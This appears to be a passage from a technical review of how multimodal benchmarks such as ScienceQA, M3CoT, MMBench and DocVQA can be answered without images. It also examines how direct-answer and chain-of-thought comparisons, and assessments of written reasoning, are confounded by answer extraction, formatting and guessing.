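The patterns can be very simple. More than half of the answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions are "2". Books appear in 64 of CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, and they are the right answer to 60 of them.

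The results on MMMU show why this test can disagree with an ordinary text-only baseline. Training barely improved Qwen2-7B's score, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images. Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o mostly used knowledge from its earlier training rather than patterns in the benchmark.

None of the five benchmarks in this reference was tested directly, but MMStar, which was tested, includes items from two of them. According to *Losing Visual Needles in Image Haystacks* (2024), 366 of MMStar's 1,500 items come from MMBench and 69 from ScienceQA. These items had already passed a filter to remove questions answerable without the image, as well as a manual review, so the small gain on MMStar is weak evidence about the full benchmarks.

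ScienceQA would be an obvious candidate for the test because so many of its items are variants of one another. The result would need careful interpretation, since a model trained on four-fifths of the items could learn a real rule about magnets as easily as a quirk of the options. M3CoT is another candidate because language models wrote many of its options. Brown and colleagues note that SWAG and HellaSwag, two text benchmarks, were built by replacing machine-written wrong answers that a program could easily reject.

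### MMGist's text-only audit

The largest recent audit, *MMGist* (Yuan, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), tested what current models can answer from the text alone. It gave 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks, without their images, to five models from different companies, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model answered each item eight times, for 40 answers per item. *MMGist* then removed yes/no items with average accuracy above 80% and other items with average accuracy above 50%, which eliminated 9,465 items, or 40.7%.

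Using several models and repeated answers makes the result less dependent on one model's lucky guesses than GPT-4's single score on MMBench. The highest text-only accuracy was 66.7%, on AI2D, a set of questions about school-science diagrams. The 18 sources included none of the five benchmarks covered here. AI2D's subject is close to ScienceQA's, but its score can't replace a new test of ScienceQA.

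The thresholds would also need changing for ScienceQA. Just over half of its items have only two options, and many of these are not yes/no questions. Random guessing gets 50% on two-option items, and Yuan and colleagues remove an item when accuracy on it is above 50%. Their rule would therefore discard many items that the models had only guessed.

### Withholding the image, the question or both

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, also hid the question. They tested 14 VLMs on ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench under four conditions: with both the image and the question, with only the image, with only the question, and with neither. The models always saw the answer options and had to reply with a single letter.

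Hiding the question can expose a shortcut that a text-only baseline would miss. One ScienceQA item asks for the capital of Wyoming and includes a map with the state highlighted. A model can find the answer, Cheyenne, from the question alone, or from the map and the list of cities alone, because the options make the question easy to guess. An item that asks for the tertiary consumer in a food web requires both the image and the question, because the diagram shows which organisms eat which but not which role the item asks about.

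Zhang and colleagues fit a statistical model to the answers, so that they can separate an item's properties from the abilities of the VLMs. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

$$P = \sigma\big(\phi(c)^\top (a \odot \theta - b)\big), \qquad \phi(c) = (1,\; c_v,\; c_t,\; c_v c_t)$$

Here $c_v$ is 1 if the VLM receives the image and 0 if not, and $c_t$ does the same for the question. The vector $\theta$ holds four abilities of the VLM: a base level, use of the image, use of the text, and use of both together. The vector $a$ describes how strongly the item depends on each ability, and the vector $b$ describes how difficult the item is. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The last entry of $\phi(c)$ is 1 only when the VLM receives both the image and the question.

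The method also separately estimates where the information about the answer lies, which makes it less dependent on the particular VLMs. It then puts each item into one of four classes: the image is enough, the text is enough, either is enough, or both are needed. For the last class, the key quantity is the probability of a correct answer with both sources minus the higher of the two single-source probabilities.

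To check the method's classes, the researchers asked people to answer 1,000 items from each benchmark with either the image or the question hidden. On ScienceQA, the method matched the human result for 60.7% of items, compared with 57.0% for the best earlier method and 25.1% for random assignment. Because it differs from the human result on about two items in five, it is better suited to describing a whole benchmark than to deciding which items to delete.

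The human labels are vulnerable to guessing. Zhang and colleagues treated the text as sufficient if at least three of five people answered correctly without the image. On a two-option item, five people who guess will reach that majority half the time. One ScienceQA item asks whether a black rockfish or a sea otter contains matter that was once part of phytoplankton. The researchers classed the text as sufficient because people chose the rockfish without seeing the food web. But a sea otter that eats clams also contains such matter, so people may have chosen the expected answer by luck.

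Results were more encouraging on VLMs that were not used to fit the method. On ScienceQA items classed as needing both sources, Qwen models were 11 points more accurate with both than with the better single source, and Ministral models were 13 points more accurate. The classes therefore carry over to other VLMs to some extent, even if many individual labels are wrong.

### When knowledge replaces the image

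ScienceQA's Wyoming question comes from school material, and a pupil who answers it from memory because they know the capital has learned what the lesson was meant to teach. This makes ScienceQA defensible as a test of science and geography, but not as a test of reasoning about images.

Whether an item needs its image also depends on who is answering. Someone who knows what falcons do with their feet doesn't need a picture of one, and the map in a question about Wyoming's capital is little help if the person has forgotten the answer. A language model's knowledge grows with its size and training. Brown and colleagues found that scores without images rose with the size of the language model on MMMU but stayed flat on VSI-Bench, where the answers depend on a particular room. A filter based on language models from early 2024, such as MMBench's, may therefore keep items that a current model can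 answer from the text.

Zhang and colleagues warn that if the tested VLMs read molecular diagrams poorly, an item may seem to need both the image and the text even though a better model could answer it from the diagram alone.

People's judgements don't establish how many items need the image either. Huang and colleagues judged that only 2.97% of MMMU's items could be answered without it, but the five models in Yuan and colleagues' audit averaged 51.2% on MMMU from the text alone. Guessing explains part of that score. The rest could come from expert knowledge that makes one option more likely, or from contamination, and a text-only score doesn't separate the two.

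The most useful baseline for a claim about a particular VLM is its own score without images, under the same prompt and scoring rule. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports this baseline alongside the score with images for 28 models on a different science benchmark. Without the images, accuracy was 14.5 points lower on average, but the models still answered 59% as many questions correctly. They stated that necessary visual evidence was missing in only 9.2% of cases, so a researcher might not notice from the answers that the images had been left out.

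## Experiments that compare direct answers with chain-of-thought

To check whether a benchmark tests reasoning, researchers give a model the same items under two prompts, one asking for a direct answer and one asking it to reason in writing first. A higher score with written reasoning might suggest that the benchmark tests reasoning. But the second prompt also changes the length and wording of the output, so the gain can come from answers that are easier for the scorer to read. Likewise, a lower score can come from worse reasoning or from answers that are harder to read. An unchanged score is also inconclusive, since a model may work out an answer without writing the steps down.

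### ScienceQA's early gains

In 2022, Lu and colleagues reported that chain-of-thought improved ScienceQA scores for GPT-3, which they prompted with two solved examples, and for UnifiedQA, a small language model they trained on the benchmark. They gave both models captions instead of images and counted the option most similar to the output as the model's answer.

| Model | What it wrote | All items | Items with an image |
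|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Answer only | 73.97% | 67.28% |
| GPT-3 | Answer, lecture, explanation | 75.17% | 67.43% |
| UnifiedQA | Answer only | 70.12% | 61.38% |
| UnifiedQA | Answer, lecture, explanation | 74.11% | 66.53% |

With chain-of-thought, accuracy on ScienceQA rose by 1.20 points for GPT-3 and 3.99 for UnifiedQA, but both models wrote the answer before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have helped them reach it. UnifiedQA probably gained from its training, because a model trained to reproduce thousands of explanations may learn more than one trained only on the answers. GPT-3 may have gained from the explanations in its two prompt examples. It answered 51 more of the 4,241 test questions correctly, but only about three more of the roughly 2,000 that include an image.

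GPT-3 was much less accurate when it wrote the lecture or explanation before the answer. Lu and colleagues mainly blame unfinished outputs, but length alone doesn't explain the results well. Lectures average 125 words and explanations 48, yet GPT-3 scored higher with only a lecture before the answer (60.6%) than with only an explanation (56.0%). It scored 73.6% with the answer first. Some of its explanations may have led it to the wrong option.

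The same paper estimates how much good explanations could help. GPT-3 scored 94.13% when the prompt included the benchmark's own lecture and explanation, but 73.59% with the lecture alone, so almost all of the improvement came from the explanation. ScienceQA's explanations often end by stating the answer, so GPT-3 may have scored 94.13% more by reading the answer in the prompt than by reasoning.

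### Rationales that contradict the image

In *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) investigated why writing the reasoning first lowered accuracy on ScienceQA. They trained a language model with about 200 million parameters to write a rationale, an answer or both. They then split the task between two models, one that wrote the rationale and another that read it and chose the answer, and called this method Multimodal-CoT.

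| What the system produced | Image information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | None | 81.63% |
| Rationale, then answer | None | 69.32% |
| Answer, then rationale | None | 69.68% |
| Rationale, then answer from a second model | None | 78.57% |
| Rationale, then answer from a second model | Caption | 79.37% |
| Rationale, then answer from a second model | Image features | 85.31% |
| Answer only | Image features | 82.62% |

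Writing the rationale first lowered accuracy by 12.31 points. The length limit did not cause the drop, because every output was under 400 tokens and the limit was 512. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 errors that the two-stage system made without images and found that 56% involved a rationale with invented details. In one example, the model had to decide whether two magnets attract or repel each other. It wrote that the two south poles were closest and concluded that the magnets repel, but the picture shows a north pole facing a south pole.

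The rationale in that example closely follows ScienceQA's usual wording but gets one crucial fact wrong. The rationales could therefore overlap with the reference texts by about 91% on average, on a standard measure of shared wording, and still mislead the second model. Once both models received features from an image-recognition model, the system corrected 60.7% of the errors that involved invented rationales.

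But invented rationales cannot fully explain the 12-point drop. Accuracy fell almost as much when the model wrote its answer first, and a rationale written after the answer can't affect it. The training itself may be responsible, because most of the text the model learned to produce was rationale and only a few words were the answer. UnifiedQA had gained from the same answer-first order, so the effect of training on explanations appears to depend on the model and the setup.

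The fairest test of the two-stage method compares it with direct answering by a model that also receives image features. The two-stage method gains 2.69 points, or about 114 questions. For a larger version with 738 million parameters, the gain is 5.89 points, from 84.56% to 90.45%. These results favor written reasoning on ScienceQA, although the two-stage system uses two trained models where direct answering uses one. They come from small models trained on the benchmark's own explanations, so they don't show how prompting for chain-of-thought would affect the accuracy of a large general-purpose VLM.

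### M3CoT and the 13-billion-parameter claim

Chen and colleagues tested general-purpose VLMs on M3CoT without training them on it. They concluded that chain-of-thought helps only models with at least 13 billion parameters.

The last column below gives each change as a number of questions. The paper's scores for each subject are consistent with a total of 2,318 questions, slightly fewer than in the official test split.

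| Model | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Change in points | Change in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosmos-2 (2B) | 23.17% | 18.68% | −4.49 | −104 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 36.11% | 35.76% | −0.35 | −8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.63% | 35.81% | −0.82 | −19 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 35.94% | 36.07% | +0.13 | +3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 27.05% | 39.52% | +12.47 | +289 |
| CogVLM-17B | 37.19% | 38.91% | +1.72 | +40 |
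| Gemini | 45.17% | 47.50% | +2.33 | +54 |
| GPT-4V | 56.95% | 62.60% | +5.65 | +131 |

The direction of every change fits the claim, but most of the individual results are weak evidence for it. InstructBLIP-13B answered only three more questions correctly with chain-of-thought. The two InstructBLIP models also have identical chain-of-thought scores, to two decimal places, in eight of the nine subjects. Models of different sizes would rarely match like this, so one row may have been copied by mistake, in which case the effect on the 7B model is unknown. Google and OpenAI have not published the sizes of Gemini and GPT-4V, so those models' results cannot help locate a size threshold.

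The largest gain, LLaVA-1.5-13B's 12.47 points, depends on a suspiciously low direct score. With direct answering, the model did slightly worse than random guessing (28.56%) and almost ten points worse than the 7B version. It scored at least 35.98% with each of the study's other three prompts. On social commonsense questions, it scored 23.55% with direct answering and 64.05% with chain-of-thought, while the 7B version scored 58.26% with direct answering. The larger model could evidently answer many of these questions, but something about the direct prompt or answer extraction kept its direct score low.

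The mathematics scores are another reason to doubt that better reasoning produced the gain. The subject scores imply that LLaVA-1.5-13B answered 69 of 241 mathematics questions correctly with direct answering and 66 with chain-of-thought. Step-by-step work should help in mathematics if it helps anywhere, though the problems may have been too hard for this model with any prompt. If the 13B model's direct score had matched the 7B version's, its overall gain would have been 2.89 points.

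Kosmos-2's results are even less useful as evidence about reasoning. Under a prompt that asked it to describe the image first, the model scored 0.04%, which is one correct answer in the whole test. A model that guessed would get more than 600 right. Suppose the scorer counts unreadable outputs as wrong and the model's readable answers are at least as good as guesses. The share of readable outputs $u$ then has an upper limit:

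$$u \leq \frac{\text{score}}{\text{chance score}}$$

For Kosmos-2's chain-of-thought score, the limit on the share of outputs with a readable answer is 18.68/28.56, or about 65%, so at least a third had none. Its direct score implies that at least 19% of its direct outputs had none either. The 4.49-point drop from direct to chain-of-thought could come entirely from failures to extract an answer. LLaVA-1.5-13B had a similar problem when Chen and colleagues put solved examples with images in its prompt. It scored 35.07% with one example and 14.13% with four, so at most about half of its outputs with four examples were readable.

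Without Kosmos-2 and the doubtful InstructBLIP row, the only evidence that chain-of-thought fails below 13 billion parameters is that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 19 fewer questions correctly with it than without it. Without LLaVA-1.5-13B's doubtful gain as well, the table supports only the weaker conclusion that GPT-4V, the strongest model of the time, gained the most. GPT-4V's direct score was already far above chance. It answered 131 more questions correctly with chain-of-thought, and about half of that gain came from natural science.

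Even for strong models, the effect of chain-of-thought depended on the subject and the prompt. Gemini gained 8.43 points in natural science but lost 11.16 in social commonsense, and its correct answers in mathematics fell from 71 to 52. Prompting GPT-4V to describe the image before answering lowered its overall accuracy to 53.54%, below its score when answering directly.

### Newer models on M3CoT's social questions

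*Cognitive Chain-of-Thought (CoCoT)* repeats the comparison on M3CoT's social science and social commonsense questions. The paper first appeared in July 2025, but the scores below come from a later revision that includes newer models. The last column shows scores for the paper's own prompt, which asks a model to describe what is visible, interpret the situation and then judge which answer fits best.

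| Model | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Change in points | Three-stage prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.23% | 59.12% | +1.89 | 69.22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.10% | 62.82% | −2.28 | 71.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.30% | 76.06% | −2.24 | 80.00% |
| o1 | 81.40% | 66.25% | −15.15 | 81.46% |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 80.02% | 68.34% | −11.68 | 80.50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, thinking mode | 81.76% | 81.17% | −0.59 | 82.68% |
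| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 48.10% | 38.78% | −9.32 | 50.00% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.54% | 40.72% | −15.82 | 54.78% |

The changes in this table are calculated from the scores beside them. The paper's appendix rounds some of the changes it reports, giving −3.00 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet where the main text gives −2.28.

GPT-4o is the only model here that improved with the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt. GPT-5.2 and o1 lost more than ten points, but they are reasoning models, which can reason before answering under either prompt. Asking them to think step by step should affect how they present their answers more than whether they reason, so their losses may not contradict the idea that strong models benefit most from chain-of-thought.

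Results with the three-stage prompt support this suspicion. That prompt also requires written reasoning, yet o1 scored 81.46% with it, almost the same as with the direct prompt. Its template separates the reasoning from the answer and requires the answer to be only a letter. If the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt lacked this requirement, unreadable answers could account for much of o1's drop in score. GPT-4o's gain of almost 12 points suggests that the stages themselves may also help, but a comparison that changes both the reasoning instructions and the answer format cannot separate their effects.

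Training can also change a model's reasoning without a longer prompt. In the same paper, researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on examples of three-stage reasoning, then tested it with the direct prompt. Its score on 993 social questions rose from 56.54% to 58.8%, or about 22 more correct answers. Without this training, asking the model to reason step by step lowered its score by 15.82 points.

### MMBench and separate tests of perception and reasoning

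Liu and colleagues reported no encouraging results from chain-of-thought on MMBench. The overall score is poorly suited to detecting a benefit because 64% of the items test perception rather than reasoning. CircularEval further lowers the score of a model whose longer outputs are sometimes unreadable, because an item counts as wrong if the answer is missing in any rotation of the answer options.

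A better design tests perception and reasoning separately. *MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with 293 perception questions and 837 reasoning questions. The direct prompt is "Please directly provide the final answer without any other output." The chain-of-thought prompt asks for all the intermediate steps, then a final answer. GPT-4o mini extracts the answer from both kinds of output before comparing it with the reference, so a wordy answer does not automatically lose credit.

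| Model | Perception, direct | Perception, CoT | Change | Reasoning, direct | Reasoning, CoT | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | 71.0% | −1.0 | 35.5% | 40.6% | +5.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 75.4% | 68.9% | −6.5 | 36.2% | 38.6% | +2.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 63.1% | 60.1% | −3.1 | 30.8% | 26.0% | −4.8 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 64.2% | 57.3% | −6.8 | 29.4% | 30.3% | +0.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 60.8% | 61.1% | +0.3 | 28.2% | 27.6% | −0.6 |
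| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 49.8% | 46.1% | −3.8 | 19.4% | 16.4% | −3.0 |

Nine of the 14 models in the study followed the direct prompt. Chain-of-thought lowered the perception scores of seven of these nine. On the reasoning questions, it raised the scores of five and lowered those of four. The changes on perception reflect few questions, however. The largest loss, InternVL2.5-8B's 6.8 points, amounts to about 20 questions.

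The results also contradict a strict threshold at 13 billion parameters. With chain-of-thought, InternVL2.5-8B and another version of the same model gained slightly on the reasoning questions, while LLaVA-OneVision-72B lost slightly. Size still seems to matter within a model family, since chain-of-thought had a more favorable effect on the larger model's reasoning score in both the Qwen and LLaVA pairs above.

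To sort the questions into the two tasks, Jiang and colleagues first ran GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-7B with both prompts and treated better results with chain-of-thought as a sign that a group of questions required reasoning. Experts then reviewed each question. A benefit from chain-of-thought on reasoning tasks is therefore partly built into the benchmark, at least for those two models. The sorting did not guarantee a benefit, however, since Qwen2-VL-7B did worse with chain-of-thought on both tasks.

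The other five models, including the reasoning models QVQ-72B and Kimi k1.5, wrote long reasoning even when instructed not to. Jiang and colleagues mark the comparisons for these models as unreliable. A difference near zero may only mean that the model wrote long reasoning under both prompts.

These separate scores show how an overall score can hide a benefit. Suppose Qwen2-VL-72B's changes on MMBench were the same as on MME-CoT. With MMBench's mix of 64.3% perception and 35.7% reasoning, its overall score would change by

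$$0.643 \times (-6.5) + 0.357 \times 2.4 \approx -3.3 \text{ points,}$$

even though it had improved at reasoning. GPT-4o's changes would give a gain of about 1.2 points. The benchmarks contain different questions, so these are illustrations rather than predictions, but they suggest that anyone testing chain-of-thought on MMBench should report its two branches separately.

### Attention to the image during long reasoning

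Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) propose in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* that writing out steps can make a model worse at perceiving images because it relies less on the image as its reasoning grows longer. They call this visual forgetting.

One study tested three VLMs trained to reason, on two benchmarks that emphasise mathematics and logic (MathVerse and LogicVista) and two that emphasise vision (MMStar and HallusionBench). Because MMStar includes items from MMBench and ScienceQA, the results are relevant to those benchmarks too. The researchers interrupted each model at several points in its reasoning and made it answer immediately, so they could track how its accuracy changed from no reasoning to full reasoning.

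Accuracy usually rose over the first part of the reasoning, then levelled off and sometimes fell. On the two vision benchmarks it ended more than two points below its peak, which cancelled almost all of the earlier gain. Comparing only direct answers with full reasoning would therefore have suggested that reasoning hardly matters on those benchmarks.

GPT-5 then classified the errors that one of the models, Vision-R1, made after full reasoning. Misreading the image accounted for 55.23% of them and faulty logic for 33.05%. More than half of the image errors were "recoverable", meaning that the model had given the right answer at an earlier stopping point. This test is generous, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, because the model gets another chance at each stopping point. On a four-option item, a model that guessed at random at each of five points would be right at least once 76% of the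 time.

The direct evidence for visual forgetting comes from the model's attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier piece of the input or output contributes to the next word. In an example from MathVerse, the share of attention on the image fell to almost nothing as the reasoning continued. Some decline is inevitable because the text grows while the image stays the same size. If attention were spread evenly and an image took up 1,000 tokens, the image's share would be 91% after 100 tokens of text and 50% after 1,000. A falling share is therefore not necessarily a sign of a fault, although this dilution would not bring it close to zero.

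Changing the model's input is a stronger test. Tian and colleagues inserted the image again at four points in the reasoning, which raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points over ordinary reasoning. Inserting a sentence such as "I need to see the image" also helped, but less. Repeating the image should have made little difference if the models had still been using it fully. The modest gain suggests that some errors occur because the models use the image less as the reasoning continues, and that others occur because the models misinterpret the image from the start.

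### A comparison from medicine

Medical images are a useful comparison because their details are often hard to see. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLMs on five sets of medical questions and averaged three runs for each result. For direct answers, they asked the models for a single word or phrase. For chain-of-thought, they asked the models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a marked box.

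All seven models had a lower average with chain-of-thought than with direct answers. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 72.13% to 67.04%, Qwen3-VL-8B from 62.43% to 59.10%, and Hulu-Med-7B, a specialist medical model, from 76.42% to 62.09%. The chain-of-thought score was higher in only one of the 35 pairs of scores, by 0.08 points.

Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to poor perception. They argue that a model first describes the image in words and then reasons increasingly from those words, so an early mistake carries through to the answer. When they blurred the images for two of the models, accuracy fell faster with chain-of-thought than with direct answering. Removing the images also lowered chain-of-thought accuracy more than direct-answer accuracy. A high direct-answer score can therefore partly reflect guesses from the question's wording, which would make chain-of-thought look worse than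 it is at using the image.

The researchers also gave four models the location of the relevant area and a description written by a stronger model. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 66.16% to 84.45% with chain-of-thought and from 71.91% to 84.35% with direct answers. This help with perception removed chain-of-thought's disadvantage and left the two methods almost equal. The descriptions may also have contained the answer, so the gains may not come only from better perception.

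Answer format is another possible cause, especially for Hulu-Med-7B. Some of the medical questions are open-ended, and a specialist model may have learned to answer them in the short form the scorer is designed for. Even with both kinds of help, its chain-of-thought score on the same questions was 77.85%, against 88.50% for direct answers. This is consistent with better perception solving only part of the problem.

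Chain-of-thought improved Qwen3-VL's accuracy on all five non-medical question sets that Wu and colleagues tried, including one they call ScienceQA. They cite an unrelated dataset about scholarly articles with the same name, but the school-science benchmark fits better with the other image-based tests in their list. If they used the school-science questions, reasoning first helps a current open model on the same benchmark where it lowered GPT-3's score by more than ten points.

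### Lost accuracy and wordy answers on DocVQA and InfographicVQA

On the two document benchmarks, prompts can easily score differently just because their answers differ in length, since ANLS gives no credit to a correct answer inside a full sentence. Benkirane and colleagues' test of GPT-5 mini on 500 DocVQA questions can be used to estimate the effects of answer length and correctness separately. Chain-of-thought raised exact matches by 26.6 points, from 45.4% to 72.0%, but raised the share of outputs that contained the answer by only 3.2 points, from 81.4% to 84.6%.

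With the generic prompt, about 56% of the outputs that contained the answer matched it exactly (45.4/81.4). With the chain-of-thought prompt, 85% did. If the form of the answers had stayed the same, the extra correct answers would have raised exact matches only to

$$84.6\% \times \frac{45.4}{81.4} \approx 47.2\%,$$

a gain of 1.8 points. The remaining 24.8 points came from shorter or better-formatted answers. Someone who saw only the exact matches might conclude that DocVQA requires a great deal of reasoning, when the model found just 16 more answers.

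Even those 16 answers may not reflect better reasoning, because an output can contain the reference answer by accident. GPT-5 mini is a reasoning model, so it may have reasoned even with the generic prompt. The experiment also used OCR text, so it cannot show whether long reasoning makes a model look less carefully at the page.

MME-CoT also includes questions about text in images, and its extraction step makes answer length less of a problem. For these questions, Jiang and colleagues average the changes on perception and reasoning tasks. The average change with chain-of-thought was +2.5 points for Qwen2-VL-72B, +0.9 for Qwen2-VL-7B, −1.0 for GPT-4o and −4.1 for InternVL2.5-8B. These small, mixed effects are closer to what one would expect on DocVQA than a gain of 26.6 points, because most DocVQA questions require finding and copying a short answer.

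InfographicVQA should benefit more from chain-of-thought, because some of its questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic. The overall score would understate that benefit, since about 70% of the answers are a single stretch of text from the image. The benchmark labels questions by operation, which allows a more precise test. If written reasoning improves arithmetic, accuracy should rise on the questions labelled as arithmetic and change little on those with no operation. A similar rise in both groups would suggest that the gain came from a change in answer format.

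Thinking modes create the opposite risk, that a model runs out of tokens before reaching an answer it would have found. For example, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking did not finish its search for a stand on a map. Scoring such an output as wrong lowers the accuracy measured with thinking switched on, even if the model was on course for the right answer. Fixing this requires a higher token limit, because a better answer extractor only helps when the output is wordy but complete.

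### Controls for a fair comparison

The method for extracting answers should be the same for direct and chain-of-thought prompts, and it should work equally well on both kinds of output. A regular expression can reliably read a single letter but miss an answer at the end of a paragraph. Researchers can check for this by having people read a sample of outputs from each prompt and comparing the extractor's error rates.

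Both prompts should also ask for the final answer in the same format, such as a last line containing only an option letter or a short phrase, so that the reasoning instruction is the only intended difference. In the medical study, one prompt asked for a word or phrase and the other for an answer in a box, so a model could lose points by putting a longer phrase in the box. For DocVQA and InfographicVQA, the scorer should apply ANLS only to the extracted answer, without its label.

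The output limit has to be high enough for the longest reasoning, and researchers should report how many outputs reached it. The medical study allowed 8,192 tokens, the same limit that was too low for Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking on the map. If many outputs reach the limit, researchers can raise it and run those items again. They should do this for both prompts, since reasoning models may also write at length when asked for a direct answer.

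For reasoning models, prompting for a direct answer is a poor substitute for a setting that turns thinking off. Where no such setting exists, the comparison is between two ways of prompting a reasoning model, and researchers should describe it that way. Recording how many tokens the model used under each prompt would show how different the two conditions were.

Finally, each score should be reported with the number of outputs from which the scorer could not extract an answer. Suppose a model scores 60% with direct answering and 58% with chain-of-thought, and the scorer counts unparsed outputs as wrong. If 1% of the direct outputs and 6% of the chain-of-thought outputs are unparsed, the true accuracy could be 60% to 61% for direct answering and 58% to 64% for chain-of-thought. These ranges overlap, so the result doesn't show which prompt was better. Leaving out the unparsed items would not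 solve the problem, because models tend to reason longest on hard questions, and the chain-of-thought score would then cover an easier set of questions.

With these controls in place, the most informative result is how many items chain-of-thought changed from wrong to right, and how many from right to wrong. A two-point gain could mean that it fixed 2% of the items and broke none, or that it fixed 12% and broke 10%. In the second case, reading the broken items would show whether the model misread the image, reasoned incorrectly or gave a correct answer that the scorer missed.

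## Studies that inspect the reasoning and not only the answer

None of the five official scores depends on how a model reached its answer. On M3CoT's tower item, a model that guesses C gets the same credit as one that reaches C by identifying both the wind vane and the clock.

A simple calculation shows how much guessing could contribute. Suppose a model works out a share $k$ of the items and picks at random on the rest, where chance is $g$. Its score is then

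$$k + (1-k)\,g$$

GPT-4V scored 62.60% on M3CoT, where chance is 28.56%. If it guessed at random on every question it couldn't solve, it would have solved $k \approx 48\%$ of the questions, and lucky guesses would supply about 15 points, nearly a quarter of its right answers. For the trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B that scored 84.99%, lucky guesses would supply only about 7% of the right answers. Real models can also use hints in the wording or rule out some options, so more of their right answers may lack sound reasoning.

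Researchers who inspect a model's reasoning check whether the written steps are correct and whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what determined the answer. A rationale can be correct without being faithful. For example, a model can pick an option because it is the longest and still write a correct explanation of why that option is right.

### Automatic measures of written reasoning

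Chen and colleagues rated the rationales that models wrote for M3CoT using five measures from ROSCOE, a set of automatic measures from 2023. Among them were how much of the relevant content the steps cover, whether key steps are present and how informative the steps are. Models with higher-rated rationales tended to answer more items correctly, and the researchers concluded that better rationales are one of the keys to solving M3CoT.

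That correlation is based on only a few models, and a stronger model will probably write better rationales and answer more questions correctly. It doesn't show that a good rationale led to the right answer on any particular item. Comparing one model's rationales between items it got right and items it got wrong would be more informative.

Many of ROSCOE's measures turn sentences into vectors to check how closely the steps match the question or a reference rationale, while others detect contradictions, repetition or poor grammar. None of them uses the image, so a rationale that gets one visual fact wrong, like the Multimodal-CoT example about magnets, can still score well.

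Even a perfect score for the written reasoning would be weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model could write the same text to find an answer or to justify one it had already chosen.

Measures that compare text with the image can fail too. *MiCEval* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2024) includes two rationales for a question about which pair of magnets has the stronger force. In the correct one, the distances are equal and the magnets in the second pair are larger. The wrong one has two north poles attracting each other. CLIP, a model that rates how well a text matches an image, scored the wrong rationale 0.27 and the correct one 0.26.

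### Human labels for each step

Zhou and colleagues also had people label 2,889 steps in 903 chains-of-thought from four models of the time, including GPT-4o. The questions came from eight sources, including ScienceQA, so the results are not specific to ScienceQA.

The annotators first decided whether a step described the image, reasoned from earlier steps, or did both. They checked descriptions for accuracy and relevance. Reasoning steps had to follow logically, help answer the question and add something new. A single fault in any step made the whole chain flawed. The published percentages imply these counts:

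| Chain-of-thought | Right final answer | Wrong or missing final answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault in any step | 445 | 47 | 492 |
| At least one fault | 176 | 235 | 411 |

Of the 621 right answers, 176 (28%) came with a flawed reasoning chain. This overstates how often the reasoning was wrong, because repetition alone counts as a flaw. The breakdown by type of flaw shows that at most 98 of these chains contained an irrelevant or repetitive step, so at least 78 must have contained a factual or logical error, and at most 145 did. Between 13% and 23% of the right answers therefore came with such an error.

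The share may differ on the five benchmarks. MiCEval's questions were open-ended, whereas multiple-choice questions let a model reach the right answer by luck after faulty reasoning. But newer models probably make fewer mistakes. GPT-4o, the best of the four, already answered 90.9% of the questions correctly, and 77.6% of its reasoning chains were faultless.

### Language models as graders of steps

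Human labelling is slow, so researchers often use a language model to grade the steps. Zhou and colleagues compared several such judges with their human labels. On the easier half of the data, GPT-4o agreed with the human verdict on a whole chain 76.5% of the time, while a judge that approved every chain would have agreed 68.8% of the time. On whether an image description was correct, GPT-4o agreed 74.8% of the time, less than the roughly 87% that a judge would have reached by always choosing "fully correct".

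Current judges are probably better, but even small errors add up over a long chain. Suppose a judge wrongly faults 5% of sound steps, with each error independent of the others. It would fault about 12% of flawless rationales with 2.5 steps, the ScienceQA average, and about 43% of those with 10.9 steps, the M3CoT average. M3CoT rationales would therefore look much worse even if they were equally sound.

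A judge can also be too lenient when the final answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) gives examples from text problems in which the researchers had scrambled the solution or removed part of it. In one, the judge solved the problem itself, confirmed the answer and missed that the steps were out of order. In another, it identified the reversed order but still gave full marks. Such errors would lead a study to undercount right answers with wrong reasoning.

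Scores for reasoning also depend on how a study defines a good step. *MM-THEBench* (2026) grades the thinking of reasoning models and counted only 17% to 26% of the steps as both necessary and correct. But most steps contained no hallucination (an invented detail), so many of the rejected steps were probably unnecessary rather than false. A model that double-checks its work would lose credit under this measure.

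### Changing the image to see whether the answer follows

Grading the text a model writes cannot show whether the model used what it saw. Ding, Qi and colleagues tested this in *See, Think, Use* (2026) by asking extra questions and changing the input. They applied three measures to two open models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B.

The test of seeing required the model to draw a box around every instance of the object in the question. For questions about whether an object is present, a box had to overlap the real object sufficiently. For counting questions, only the number of boxes had to be right, so a model could pass with boxes in the wrong places.

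To measure reasoning, one study replaced the image with a human-written description and asked the same question. If a model still fails, the problem is more likely to be its reasoning than its visual perception. The test is demanding for geometry problems but trivial for counting problems, where the description states the count and both models scored 100% with direct answering.

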